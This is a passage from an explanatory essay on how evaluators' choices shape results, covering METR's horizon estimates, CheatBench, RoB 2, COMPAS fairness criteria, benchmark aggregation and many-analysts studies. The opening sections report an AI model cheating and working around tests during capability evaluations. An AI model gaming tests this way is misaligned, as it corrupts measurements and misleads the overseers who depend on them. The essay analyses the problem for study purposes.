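Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *h* is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half. If β = 1 and every task takes a person eight hours, a model that succeeds on 20% of them has a horizon of two hours. If the evaluator reclassifies enough failures as successes to raise the rate to 80%, *h* becomes 32 hours. The real calculation uses tasks of many lengths, but the longest ones strongly influence a long horizon, and there are few of them.

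| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure. This suits a reader who wants to know how much work the model can be relied on to do as asked. But it may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly.

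Dropping the runs avoids guessing what the model would have done without cheating. This is reasonable if cheating is unrelated to difficulty. If models cheat mostly on tasks they can't otherwise solve, the remaining runs overstate their ability. For GPT-5.6 Sol, dropping the runs also left no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval's upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

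Counting workarounds as successes makes the most sense if the evaluator cares about what a model can bring about by any means. Finding a way around a test takes skill, and someone worried about dangerous capabilities may not want to record that skill as a failure. But such a success may reveal more about weaknesses in the test environment than about the model's ability to do the work the task was supposed to represent.

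METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The true value may lie outside their range, because all three rules count undetected cheating as success. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of both. METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

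Publishing all three estimates lets readers see how a contestable judgement affects the result, as recommended under the separation claim. But to apply any of the three rules, readers must first accept METR's decisions about which runs were cheating, and those decisions depend on a definition of cheating.

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, use a broader definition, under which an agent cheats if it attempts to violate the expectations of honest work that an assignment establishes, whether or not the assignment states them. Consulting an existing proof may be acceptable if a user only wants a theorem proved, but not in an interview that tests whether the candidate can prove it alone. The researchers argue that "nobody enumerates every way a task could be completed dishonestly", and that an explicit list would turn a test of honesty into a test of following instructions.

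This definition is closer to how people judge one another, but it leaves more room for dispute about what an assignment implied. An earlier chess test asked agents to beat the best current chess algorithms. When Phan and colleagues instead asked them to show their chess ability with other players, the cheating rate fell sharply, possibly because the original wording had seemed to allow computer help. For each of their own tests, the researchers specify in advance which act counts as cheating, and coming across a clue does not count. They therefore do most of the interpretation when they write the assignment, before any grader sees what an agent did.

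### Fixed rules, human answers

Medical researchers have a grading procedure that comes close to what defenders of the separation claim want. When they combine the results of several clinical trials, they need to know how far faults in each trial could have distorted its result. *RoB 2* presents a tool for judging this. Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, recommends the tool to its reviewers. The tool covers five domains: how the trial assigned patients to treatments, departures from the planned treatment, missing data, the measurement of outcomes, and the choice of which results to report.

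Within each domain, reviewers answer the tool's signalling questions with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, by Higgins, Savović and colleagues, explains that an algorithm then proposes a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk. One question in the first domain is whether staff could have known which treatment the next patient would receive. If they probably could, the algorithm proposes high risk whatever the other answers are. If the trial report gives no information, the algorithm proposes "some concerns", or high risk if differences between the patient groups suggest a problem with the assignment.

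Reviewers use their judgement to answer the questions, and a deterministic rule converts the answers into ratings. If two reviewers rate a trial differently, they can look for the question they answered differently and reread the same passage of the trial report. With a looser rubric, they might learn only that one of them found the trial more worrying.

Writing the rules also took judgement. *RoB 2*'s predecessor had no algorithms, and according to *Algorithms for reaching risk-of-bias judgments in randomised trials*, users asked for them. A working group for each domain wrote the questions before the algorithms were developed. Cochrane's *Risk of Bias 2 templates* instructs reviewers to justify every answer, run the algorithm and then confirm their own judgement, which may differ from the algorithm's proposal. The tool is therefore not fully mechanical, but a reader can see where a reviewer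 departed from the rule.

Evidence on whether this structure improves agreement is encouraging but limited. In *The effectiveness of preoperative rehabilitation programmes on postoperative outcomes*, a review of exercise programmes before knee-ligament surgery, two reviewers applied RoB 2 independently and agreed on 83% of the domain ratings (kappa 0.73). But they worked on the same review, so they may have had a common understanding of the questions that reviewers who didn't know each other would not share.

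Agreement was much worse when strangers used the older tool. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* compared the ratings in published Cochrane reviews of physical therapy with those of outsiders who had not seen them. For the overall rating, kappa was 0.02. The largest source of disagreement was whether to rate a trial's risk as "high" or "unclear". In 45 cases, the Cochrane reviewers chose "high" and the outsiders chose "unclear". The two results don't show how much RoB 2 improved agreement, because the trials, the reviewers and the reviewers' relationship to one another also differed.

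Agreement also varied with the question. *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* compared the ratings that different reviews had given the same trials, again with the older tool. Kappa was 0.818 for whether the trial had concealed the assignment of patients, which can often be read directly from its report, and 0.365 for how it had handled incomplete data. Kappa was −0.037 for whether patients and staff were unaware of the treatment, but this value may be misleading. Patients can usually tell which exercises they are doing, so nearly all such trials may deserve the same rating. When nearly all ratings are the same, chance agreement is high, and kappa can fall to zero even if reviewers seldom disagree.

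Detailed rules and training may both help raters agree. *Effect of standardized training on the reliability* reports that its team had obtained higher kappas than earlier researchers, and suggests two possible causes. The team had written specific decision rules before it began, and had trained its raters intensively. The paper is a plan for testing this explanation, so it can't confirm that the explanation is right.

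Developers have also begun to automate the part of the procedure that RoB 2 left to people. *ROBoto2* (Hevia, Chintalapati and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which an AI model suggests answers to the signalling questions and shows supporting passages, and reviewers correct its output. This could save much labour. It could also make reviewers agree more because they all start from the same suggestions, as the sleep scorers did, and a higher kappa would not show whether the suggestions were right.

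### Written rules and new cases

However detailed a rubric is, somebody has to apply it to answers its writers never saw. Ludwig Wittgenstein described the underlying difficulty in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher trains a pupil to write the series 0, 2, 4, 6 by adding two each time. The pupil does this correctly up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004 and 1,008. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he went on in the same way. His earlier answers fit both the rule the teacher meant and "add two up to 1,000 and four after that". The teacher could add a rule for applying the first, but the pupil might apply that one unexpectedly too.

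Wittgenstein thought that people follow most rules without interpreting them, because they have had similar training and belong to the same practice, so he did not conclude that rules can mean anything. On this account, graders using a rubric agree partly because of what they already share, which is a good reason to train them together and to be cautious when outsiders take over the grading.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a more practical version in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Suppose a rule bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it's unclear whether it covers a toy car with an electric motor. Hart called this feature of general rules their open texture. He thought it unavoidable, because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and because they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. They may not have weighed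 children's pleasure against other visitors' peace until somebody drives a toy car through the park.

The criterion "says when unsure" has plenty of clear cases. "I'm not certain, but I think it was 1912" meets it, and "It was 1912" does not. If a new assistant writes "1912 (70%)", a person with the old rubric might notice that this is a new kind of answer and ask the evaluator what to do. A program that searches for the old list of phrases will give it zero every time, which settles the case without anyone having considered it.

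Grading with a program removes one source of variation. A program that adds two will write 1,002 after 1,000, and its grades aren't affected by fatigue or dislike of the assistant's maker, as a human grader's can be. The evaluator has to commit to a rule before the answers arrive, and anyone with the code can find out exactly what that rule does. But this doesn't show that the rule does what the evaluator meant in cases the evaluator did not foresee.

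Hart compared two kinds of game to explain how a decision can be final and still be wrong. In an ordinary game, the scorer's ruling stands even if the ball did not cross the line, but spectators can say that the scorer made a mistake. In a game he called "scorer's discretion", the score is whatever the scorer says, so no ruling can be mistaken. If an evaluator defines "says when unsure" as whatever the program accepts, the program's grades cannot be mistaken either. This returns to Bridgman's view that a concept is nothing more than its test. Keeping the criterion separate from the code lets the evaluator admit that "1912 (70%)" deserved credit, change the list of phrases and regrade all the stored answers within minutes.

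## Combining scores into one result

Analysts who accept the same records and grades can still reach opposite verdicts if they summarise the grades with different formulas. The best-known example is COMPAS, a risk score that courts across the United States use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. The software scores each defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, using the defendant's answers to questions about matters such as earlier arrests, work and housing, but not race.

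### The charge against COMPAS and the reply

In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) alleged that the software was biased against black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the calculation. The reporters obtained the scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014 and matched them with criminal records. They counted defendants as reoffenders if the police arrested them for a new offence within two years. They treated any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending, because COMPAS labels scores of 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

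| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, scored low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged as risky | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, scored low | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, flagged as risky | 1,369 | 505 |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they later reoffended. Among those who did not, COMPAS had flagged 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did, it had given a low score to 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants. COMPAS was therefore more likely to overestimate risk for black defendants and underestimate it for white defendants. ProPublica's criticism assumes that both error rates should be the same for each group.

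Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, instead used predictive parity, which requires that flagged defendants be equally likely to reoffend whatever their group. By ProPublica's own count, 63% of flagged black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended, so COMPAS came close to meeting this criterion.

COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 black defendants. ProPublica divides that number by the 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend, while the developer's method divides it by the 2,174 black defendants the tool flagged. Wrongful flags were almost twice as common for black defendants as for white defendants by ProPublica's measure, but slightly less common by the developer's (37% for black defendants and 41% for white defendants).

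People have good reason to care about each measure. A defendant who isn't going to reoffend wants to know the chance of a wrongful flag, while a judge who sees a flag wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that the maxim "treat like cases alike" can support either measure. Two defendants may be alike in how they will behave or in their scores.

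Other parts of the dispute were easier to check. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defends including people with less than two years of records in one analysis and leaving them out of another. Some critics thought ProPublica had set the cutoff for flagging someone too low. When the reporters counted only "high" scores as flags, black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely to be flagged as white defendants who did not reoffend, so the stricter cutoff made the relative gap larger. Critics could test such objections themselves because ProPublica had published its data and calculations, but no recalculation could show which group of people belonged in the denominator.

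### Why both criteria can't hold

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that the two criteria conflict whenever the groups reoffend at different rates and the tool makes mistakes. The proof uses four quantities for each group:

- *p*, the share of the group that reoffends
- PPV, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who reoffend
- FNR, the false negative rate, which is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses
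- FPR, the false positive rate, which is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags

In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend and the tool flags (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them. For every correctly flagged person there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongly flagged ones, so the number of wrongly flagged people is

(1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR) × *pN*

Dividing this by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

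FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The tool correctly flags 300 of them and wrongly flags 200 people, which is 40% of the 500 who don't reoffend. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The tool correctly flags 180 of them and wrongly flags 120 people, which is about 17% of the 700 who don't reoffend. A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders, but someone who doesn't reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

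An evaluator can decide which quantity will differ between the groups, but can't make all three equal.

| Held equal in both groups | Left to differ | Group with *p* = 0.5 | Group with *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV 60%, FNR 40% | FPR | 40% | 17% |
| PPV 60%, FPR 20% | FNR | 70% | 30% |
| FPR 30%, FNR 40% | PPV | 67% | 46% |

In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Across all defendants, PPV was 61% and FNR was 37%. If COMPAS had achieved those figures in both groups, then by the identity its false positive rates would have been about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The actual rates were 45% and 23%. A tool of similar accuracy that met the developer's criterion and missed the same share of reoffenders in each group would therefore still have had a gap of about 16 points, compared with the actual 21.

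The arithmetic starts with a given value of *p*, which here is a rate of new arrests. If the police arrest people in one group more readily for the same conduct, the two groups' values of *p* differ partly because of policing. Both sides' figures depend on the choice to use new arrests as the outcome.

The identity explains the gap but does not show that the gap is harmless. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives flagged defendants a longer penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the average penalty then differs between the two groups by the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag added 100 days, black defendants who were not going to reoffend would spend about 21 more days in custody, on average, than their white counterparts.

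Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for scores that express a probability, such as 0.7. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups. Of the people in each group who receive a score of 0.7, 70% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the negative class. People who don't reoffend have the same average score in each group.
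- Balance for the positive class. People who do reoffend have the same average score in each group.

All three can hold together only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups have equal rates of reoffending. To see why, let *x* be the average score of non-reoffenders and *y* the average score of reoffenders, with both the same in each group as the balance conditions require. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of reoffenders in it, so

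(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, or *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*)

If *p* differs between the groups, the same *x* and *y* can satisfy this equation in both only when *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which means prediction is perfect. If *p* is the same, a tool can meet all three conditions by giving everybody the score *p*, though that score would be useless for telling people apart. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the two rates are nearly equal.

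Stewart (2024), in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, gives an example in which three black defendants each score 2/3 and two of them reoffend, while three white defendants each score 1/3 and one reoffends. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but the black defendant who doesn't reoffend has twice the score of the white defendants who don't.

The theorems don't depend on software, so a judge who estimated risks by intuition would face the same conflict. The theorems also don't determine which criterion to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation.

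### Whether the conflict makes the choice arbitrary

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, examines eleven criteria from the literature and argues that fairness requires none of them, except perhaps calibration within groups. On his view, the fact that two criteria can't both hold doesn't show that every verdict on fairness merely reflects the analyst's preferred formula, because fairness may not require both.

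Hedden's argument uses an imaginary case. Each person receives a coin at random and then goes at random to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads each person's label and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. Nobody could predict better, and the algorithm doesn't use information about which room a person is in. Hedden takes it to be obviously fair.

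| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| People who get heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm violates ten of the eleven criteria, even though the rooms have equal rates of heads, because Room B contains more people whose coins are hard to predict. If a perfectly fair algorithm can violate a criterion, fairness doesn't require that criterion. Predictive parity is one of the ten, so Hedden's argument counts against the developer's criterion as well as ProPublica's. Calibration is a better defence of COMPAS. Chouldechova found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated for black and white defendants.

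Hedden still allows that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, and that people can use a fair prediction unfairly. The extra 21 days in custody could therefore be an injustice in the sentencing policy or in society, and the best remedy might be to change one of those instead of the score.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply in *People are not coins* that coins are the wrong kind of example. A coin's label describes that coin alone. A defendant can't be released repeatedly to measure how often they reoffend, so a tool such as COMPAS has to rely on records of other, similar people. Viganò and colleagues argue that this practice may infringe a person's claim to be treated as an individual, so fairness may require further conditions on how wrongful classifications are distributed. Those conditions could include criteria that the coins don't have to meet.

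One counterexample can't rule out a requirement for a different class of predictions. But Hedden describes a second case, in which any calibrated algorithm scores real people's risk of reoffending or defaulting on a loan, and the people are then assigned to rooms at random. Those predictions can rest on other people's records, and unequal error rates between the rooms still don't seem to treat anyone unfairly because of their room. The argument then depends on whether a random room can stand in for race. Hedden grants that race, unlike a room, has a history of oppression behind it and affects both how people behave and what their records contain. Someone who thinks these differences matter can hold that fairness requires equal error rates between races but not between rooms.

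Others dispute calibration, the criterion that Hedden keeps. Its defenders say that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for every group. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that each person belongs to many groups, and that a tool calibrated for some of them will be miscalibrated for others unless it predicts perfectly. This is because one can always put everyone for whom an imperfect tool's predictions are wrong into one group and everyone else into another, and the scores won't be calibrated for those two groups.

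In ProPublica's data, COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race, but about 61% of the men it rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of the women. A judge who knows only that the score is calibrated by race will overestimate the risk of a woman with a high score. The choice of groups is therefore as open to dispute as the choice of formula. A person's probability of reoffending depends on which group we compare them with, and the statistics don't determine which group is right. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

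*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* makes a different argument against calibration. It argues that people don't regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as unfair bias in itself, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be judged differently.

These exchanges support part of Hedden's case. People can give reasons for keeping or dropping a criterion, and some are good enough to change an informed reader's mind. Stewart also proposes comparing criteria by asking what each would require if it had to hold for every possible group. Calibration would then require perfect prediction. Equal error rates, in the version for scores, would require only that everyone with the same outcome get the same score, which a tool could do while giving reoffenders lower scores than everyone else. The criteria do differ in this way, but no usable tool can meet either one for every group, so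 it is less clear how much weight the difference should have in a courtroom.

### All-or-nothing scoring and sudden jumps

The scale an evaluator uses to report a score can also change the conclusion. In 2022, researchers reported that some abilities, such as adding long numbers, were absent from smaller language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule.

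Suppose a model gets each word of an answer right with probability *q*, independently of the others, and the grader gives credit only if all *L* words are right. The chance of credit is *q* raised to the power *L*. For answers of ten words, steady progress looks like this:

| Accuracy per word | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers entirely correct | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% |

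The top row rises by ten points each time, while the bottom row stays close to zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. A model that gets 0.6% of answers right has a better than even chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, which would make it appear to have no ability.

Schaeffer and his colleagues tested this on models of the GPT-3 family. When they scored arithmetic answers by how many characters were wrong, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the all-or-nothing rule but used many more questions, the smaller models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the reported jumps in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing a suitable metric.

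Those models are now several generations old, and later work has complicated the explanation. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found tasks on which models stayed at chance level until their error in predicting text fell below a threshold, even when scored with smooth metrics. Schaeffer and others found in 2024 that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on how much probability a model gives to the specific wrong answers listed. Also in 2024, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt reported that jumps gradually disappeared as models were trained on the kind of task in the test. The scoring rule explains some jumps and differences in training on the test task explain others, but at least some seem to reflect a real change in what the models can do.

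For a single task with answers of one length, changing from *q* to *q* raised to the power *L* can't change which model comes first, but it can when the evaluator averages over tasks. Suppose model D gets 90% of words right on each of two tasks, and model E gets 99% on one and 80% on the other. D leads by 90% to 89.5% on average word accuracy, but E leads by about 51% to 35% on the share of ten-word answers that are entirely correct. The second measure is better for someone who needs working telephone numbers, because one wrong digit makes a number useless. The first is more informative for a rough draft that an editor will correct.

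### Averaging across tasks

Assistants A and B from the earlier table show the same sensitivity. B has the higher average, 83 to 81, but A has the higher score on three of the five behaviours. If the evaluator ranks the assistants on each behaviour and averages the ranks, A comes first, with an average rank of 1.4 to B's 1.6. The selection, grades and equal weights have not changed.

We can now add a third assistant, C, which scores 70, 75, 80, 70 and 80 on the five behaviours, in the order of the table. C scores lower than B on all five, but it pushes A down to third place on the two where B leads. A's average rank worsens to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now comes first even though no answer from A or B has changed.

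The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that voting systems have this kind of difficulty in general. Suppose a rule has to turn any set of voters' rankings of three or more candidates into one overall ranking, and has to meet two conditions. If every voter prefers one candidate to another, the overall ranking must place that candidate higher. The order of any two candidates must depend only on how voters rank those two. Arrow showed that the only rules that meet both conditions let a single voter decide the overall ranking. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies this result to benchmarks by treating models as candidates and tasks as voters.

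Averaging the scores themselves avoids Arrow's theorem, because it uses the size of each lead as well as the order. But the result depends on the scale of each task. Suppose every answer from A and B gets a pass or a fail, and a careless grader gives the wrong mark at random on 30% of the answers for "says when unsure". A's expected score on that behaviour falls from 65 to 56, and B's falls from 85 to 64. B's lead there shrinks from 20 points to 8, which is small enough for A to win overall by 79.2 to 78.8.

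Zhang and Hardt measured how strongly changes of these two kinds affect seven real benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more a benchmark's model rankings differed from task to task, the more its overall ranking shifted after changes that should be irrelevant. They looked for changes with a large effect, so a typical change would have a smaller one.

If every task ranks the models in the same order, any sensible way of combining the scores returns that order, but the additional tasks add little information to the first. Diverse tasks provide more information about how models differ, and so the overall order depends more on how the evaluator combines the scores. As with the weighted sums for A and B, two models stay in the same order under any sensible method only if one leads on every task. An evaluator could get a stable ranking by dropping the tasks that rank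 the models differently from the rest, but those may be the tasks that readers most need to know about.

Hardt has since written a book about benchmarks. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he considers them fundamentally broken but not beyond repair, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He has studied what went wrong with them and why they drove progress anyway. In 2012, for example, a neural network's success on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying pictures, set off the current era of AI research.

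Studies suggest that benchmarks rank models more reliably than they measure ability. In 2024, Salaudeen and Hardt built an image dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately different from it, and trained well-known network designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, although their accuracies differed. A researcher could therefore have trusted ImageNet to show which design was better without trusting its scores to predict accuracy on other data.

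Language models are harder to compare in this way because developers prepare them for particular kinds of task to different degrees. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) gave 61 models the same extra training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them, and the rankings from different benchmarks became much more similar. These rankings show how well models perform after equal preparation, which is useful to a researcher comparing models to train further. A customer who will use a model as released may find the original scores more useful, even though they are less consistent.

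## How far results move when reasonable choices change

A result can change with the choice of behaviours, grading rules or formula. Researchers in several fields have measured how far results move when many such choices change together, mostly using one of two methods.

In a many-analysts study, organisers give independent teams the same data and question, then compare their answers. If each team publishes its code, anyone can reproduce each answer, so differences between the answers come from the teams' choices.

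In a multiverse analysis, one team lists the defensible options for each choice and runs every combination. Five choices with three options each give 243 analyses, and a sixth would give 729. The team reports all the results, and might find that 230 of the 243 analyses show an effect in the same direction.

A multiverse analysis covers every combination of the options its designers thought of, but no others. Many analysts may think of more options, but they are hard to recruit, and each team usually tries only a few combinations.

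### Red cards and skin tone

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 players from the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the referees they had played under during their careers. Two raters who didn't know the research question judged skin tone from photographs.

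The organisers expressed every result as an odds ratio, which is the odds of a red card for players with very dark skin divided by the odds for players with very light skin. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If players with very light skin received a red card in 4 of every 1,000 games, a ratio of 1.31 would mean about 5.2 per 1,000 for players with very dark skin.

The teams' estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found that players with darker skin received more red cards, and that the difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce it. The other nine found no significant difference. The teams used 21 different sets of control variables, the other factors an analysis adjusts for.

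The full range of estimates exaggerates how much the teams disagreed. The estimate of 2.93 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66, so it is almost useless for judging the size of the difference, and 22 of the 29 estimates lay between 1.10 and 1.48. A reader of a single team's report would probably have learned of a modest difference, but the teams differed on whether it was significant.

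One dispute was over whether to adjust for a player's club and league. The data recorded these only at the time of collection, and many players had probably moved since receiving their cards. One team leader found that the two variables might explain why some teams saw no significant difference. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used these variables to rerun their models without them, then let each team decide which version to keep.

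### Immigration and social policy

For *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The teams used survey answers from 31 countries between 1985 and 2016, and each team submitted its plan before running its models.

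The teams produced 1,253 numerical results. About a quarter showed significantly lower support where immigration was higher, 17% showed significantly higher support, and the rest showed no significant difference. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, which made 89 conclusions in all. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and said in 12 that it could not be tested with the data.

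Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain the spread by recording 107 choices and characteristics that at least three teams shared, from the statistical method to the researchers' attitudes to immigration. The design choices explained 2.6% of the variance in the numerical results, the researchers' characteristics explained at most 1.2%, and 95.2% remained unexplained.

The teams worked from largely the same data, so most of the unexplained variation must come from what they did. Breznau and colleagues attribute it to decisions so small that researchers don't notice making them. Choices may also have effects in combination that they don't have separately. The organisers simulated 2,304 models from a set list of options, which should leave no unnoticed decisions, yet 23 decisions explained only about 16% of the variance.

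This is a problem for the separation claim, which depends on evaluators stating their judgements, because a list of 107 items was not enough to predict what a team would find. But the teams' code contains every step, so a critic can still change a line and recompute the result without knowing in advance which line matters.

Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, object that the teams disagreed much less than their conclusions suggest. 90% of the standardised estimates lay between −0.037 and 0.037, so nearly all the teams found an effect close to zero. They disagreed mainly about whether the effect differed from zero, because tiny differences could put results on opposite sides of the significance cutoff. A government asking whether immigration has a large effect on support for social policy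 would have received almost the same answer from every team.

### Ecology, and a sample of published claims

Results also vary outside the social sciences. Gould, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Same data, different analysts*, recruited 174 teams with 246 analysts to work on two unpublished datasets. The questions were how the growth of blue tit nestlings relates to how many siblings they have, and how grass cover relates to the number of eucalyptus seedlings. Some teams found strong effects, some weak ones, and some effects in the opposite direction to the average. Gould and colleagues found that teams with results far from the average were no more likely than others to have used unusual variables or received poor peer reviews.

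Organisers of such studies may pick questions on which they expect analysts to disagree. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, avoids this by using a stratified random sample of 100 published studies. At least five analysts independently tested one claim from each study on its original data, producing 504 reanalyses.

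Of these reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Their estimates of effect size matched the originals less often. Only 34% fell within 0.05 of the original on a standard scale, and 57% fell within 0.20.

For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst upheld the original conclusion. This count depends on the number of analysts, and with twenty per claim it would probably have been lower. If each analyst had a 74% chance of upholding the conclusion, whatever the claim, all five would do so only 22% of the time. The higher observed figure suggests that some claims are more robust than others. If only more than half the analysts have to uphold the conclusion, the count rises to 80.

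Conclusions from experiments held up better than those from observational data. All the analysts upheld the claim in 47% of the experimental studies and 27% of the observational ones. A likely reason is that experimenters control more of the conditions in advance, which leaves analysts fewer choices.

### How much of the spread is legitimate judgement

Some of the spread comes from teams that answered different questions or made mistakes. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, which describes a many-analysts study in epidemiology, recounts how sociologists reanalysed the red-card data and found four interpretations of the question. Some teams compared how often darker and lighter players received red cards. Most asked whether referees treat otherwise similar players differently, which requires adjusting for factors such as playing position. Others looked for whatever best predicted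 red cards, and still others deliberately tried unusual methods.

Darker-skinned players could receive more red cards than lighter-skinned players even if referees were impartial. This would happen if defenders received more red cards than forwards and darker-skinned players played in defence more often. A team that reported the raw difference and a team that found no discrimination could then both be right, because they would be answering different questions.

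The sociologists fixed the question as one about discrimination and ran a multiverse analysis. They allowed three ways of treating each of age, height, weight, position, and club or country, and two ways of treating the player's record of victories, which gave 486 models. The median odds ratio was 1.28, close to the original 1.31, but the standard deviation fell from 0.45 to 0.06. Two extreme estimates account for much of the original standard deviation, which is about 0.18 without them, still well above 0.06. All 486 models gave an odds ratio above 1.

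The difference was still significant in only 68% of the models, almost the same share as among the original teams (69%). Adjusting for a player's club lowered the odds ratio by 0.12 on average. If some clubs teach a rougher style of play, an analyst should adjust for club before blaming referees. But if top clubs discriminate when they hire and also prefer players who avoid red cards, adjusting could distort the comparison. Whether to adjust is therefore open to dispute, at least until someone finds out how clubs recruit.

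Close agreement among the 486 models doesn't show that their answer is right, because they all lack the same information and could all be wrong in the same way. For example, the data don't record how many minutes each player spent on the field. The sociologists think it fairly likely that the apparent discrimination would disappear if analysts could adjust for this and other missing factors.

Mistakes also contributed to the spread. Breznau and colleagues checked every team's code, and some teams changed their results after learning of coding errors. Evidence on whether better analysts agree more is mixed. Silberzahn and colleagues found that peer ratings of quality did not explain the variation in the red-card results. However, *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* cites later work on the same study in which the analyses peers had more confidence in gave more similar results.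 In the *Nature* sample, reanalyses that reviewers rated highly were slightly less likely to support the original claim than those rated medium quality, though only 25 were rated medium.

The reanalysis is some of the best evidence for the separation claim. Once somebody had stated exactly what the number was supposed to measure, later choices changed it much less. But deciding what to measure still meant choosing between legitimate alternatives, as an evaluator does when choosing between two definitions of bias.

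### Labels from language models

Many researchers now use language models to label texts, for example as hostile or polite, and then run statistical tests on the labels. They must also choose a model and decide how to word the prompt, and small labelling errors can change a conclusion.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one party's supporters write more hostile posts than another's. Human readers find 200 hostile posts among 1,000 from each party, so there is no difference. A model finds the same 400 but also mistakes sarcasm for hostility in 50 posts from the first party and 10 from the second. It agrees with the human readers on 97% of the posts, yet its totals are 250 and 210, a statistically significant difference by a standard test. With another model, or a prompt that mentions sarcasm, the difference might disappear.

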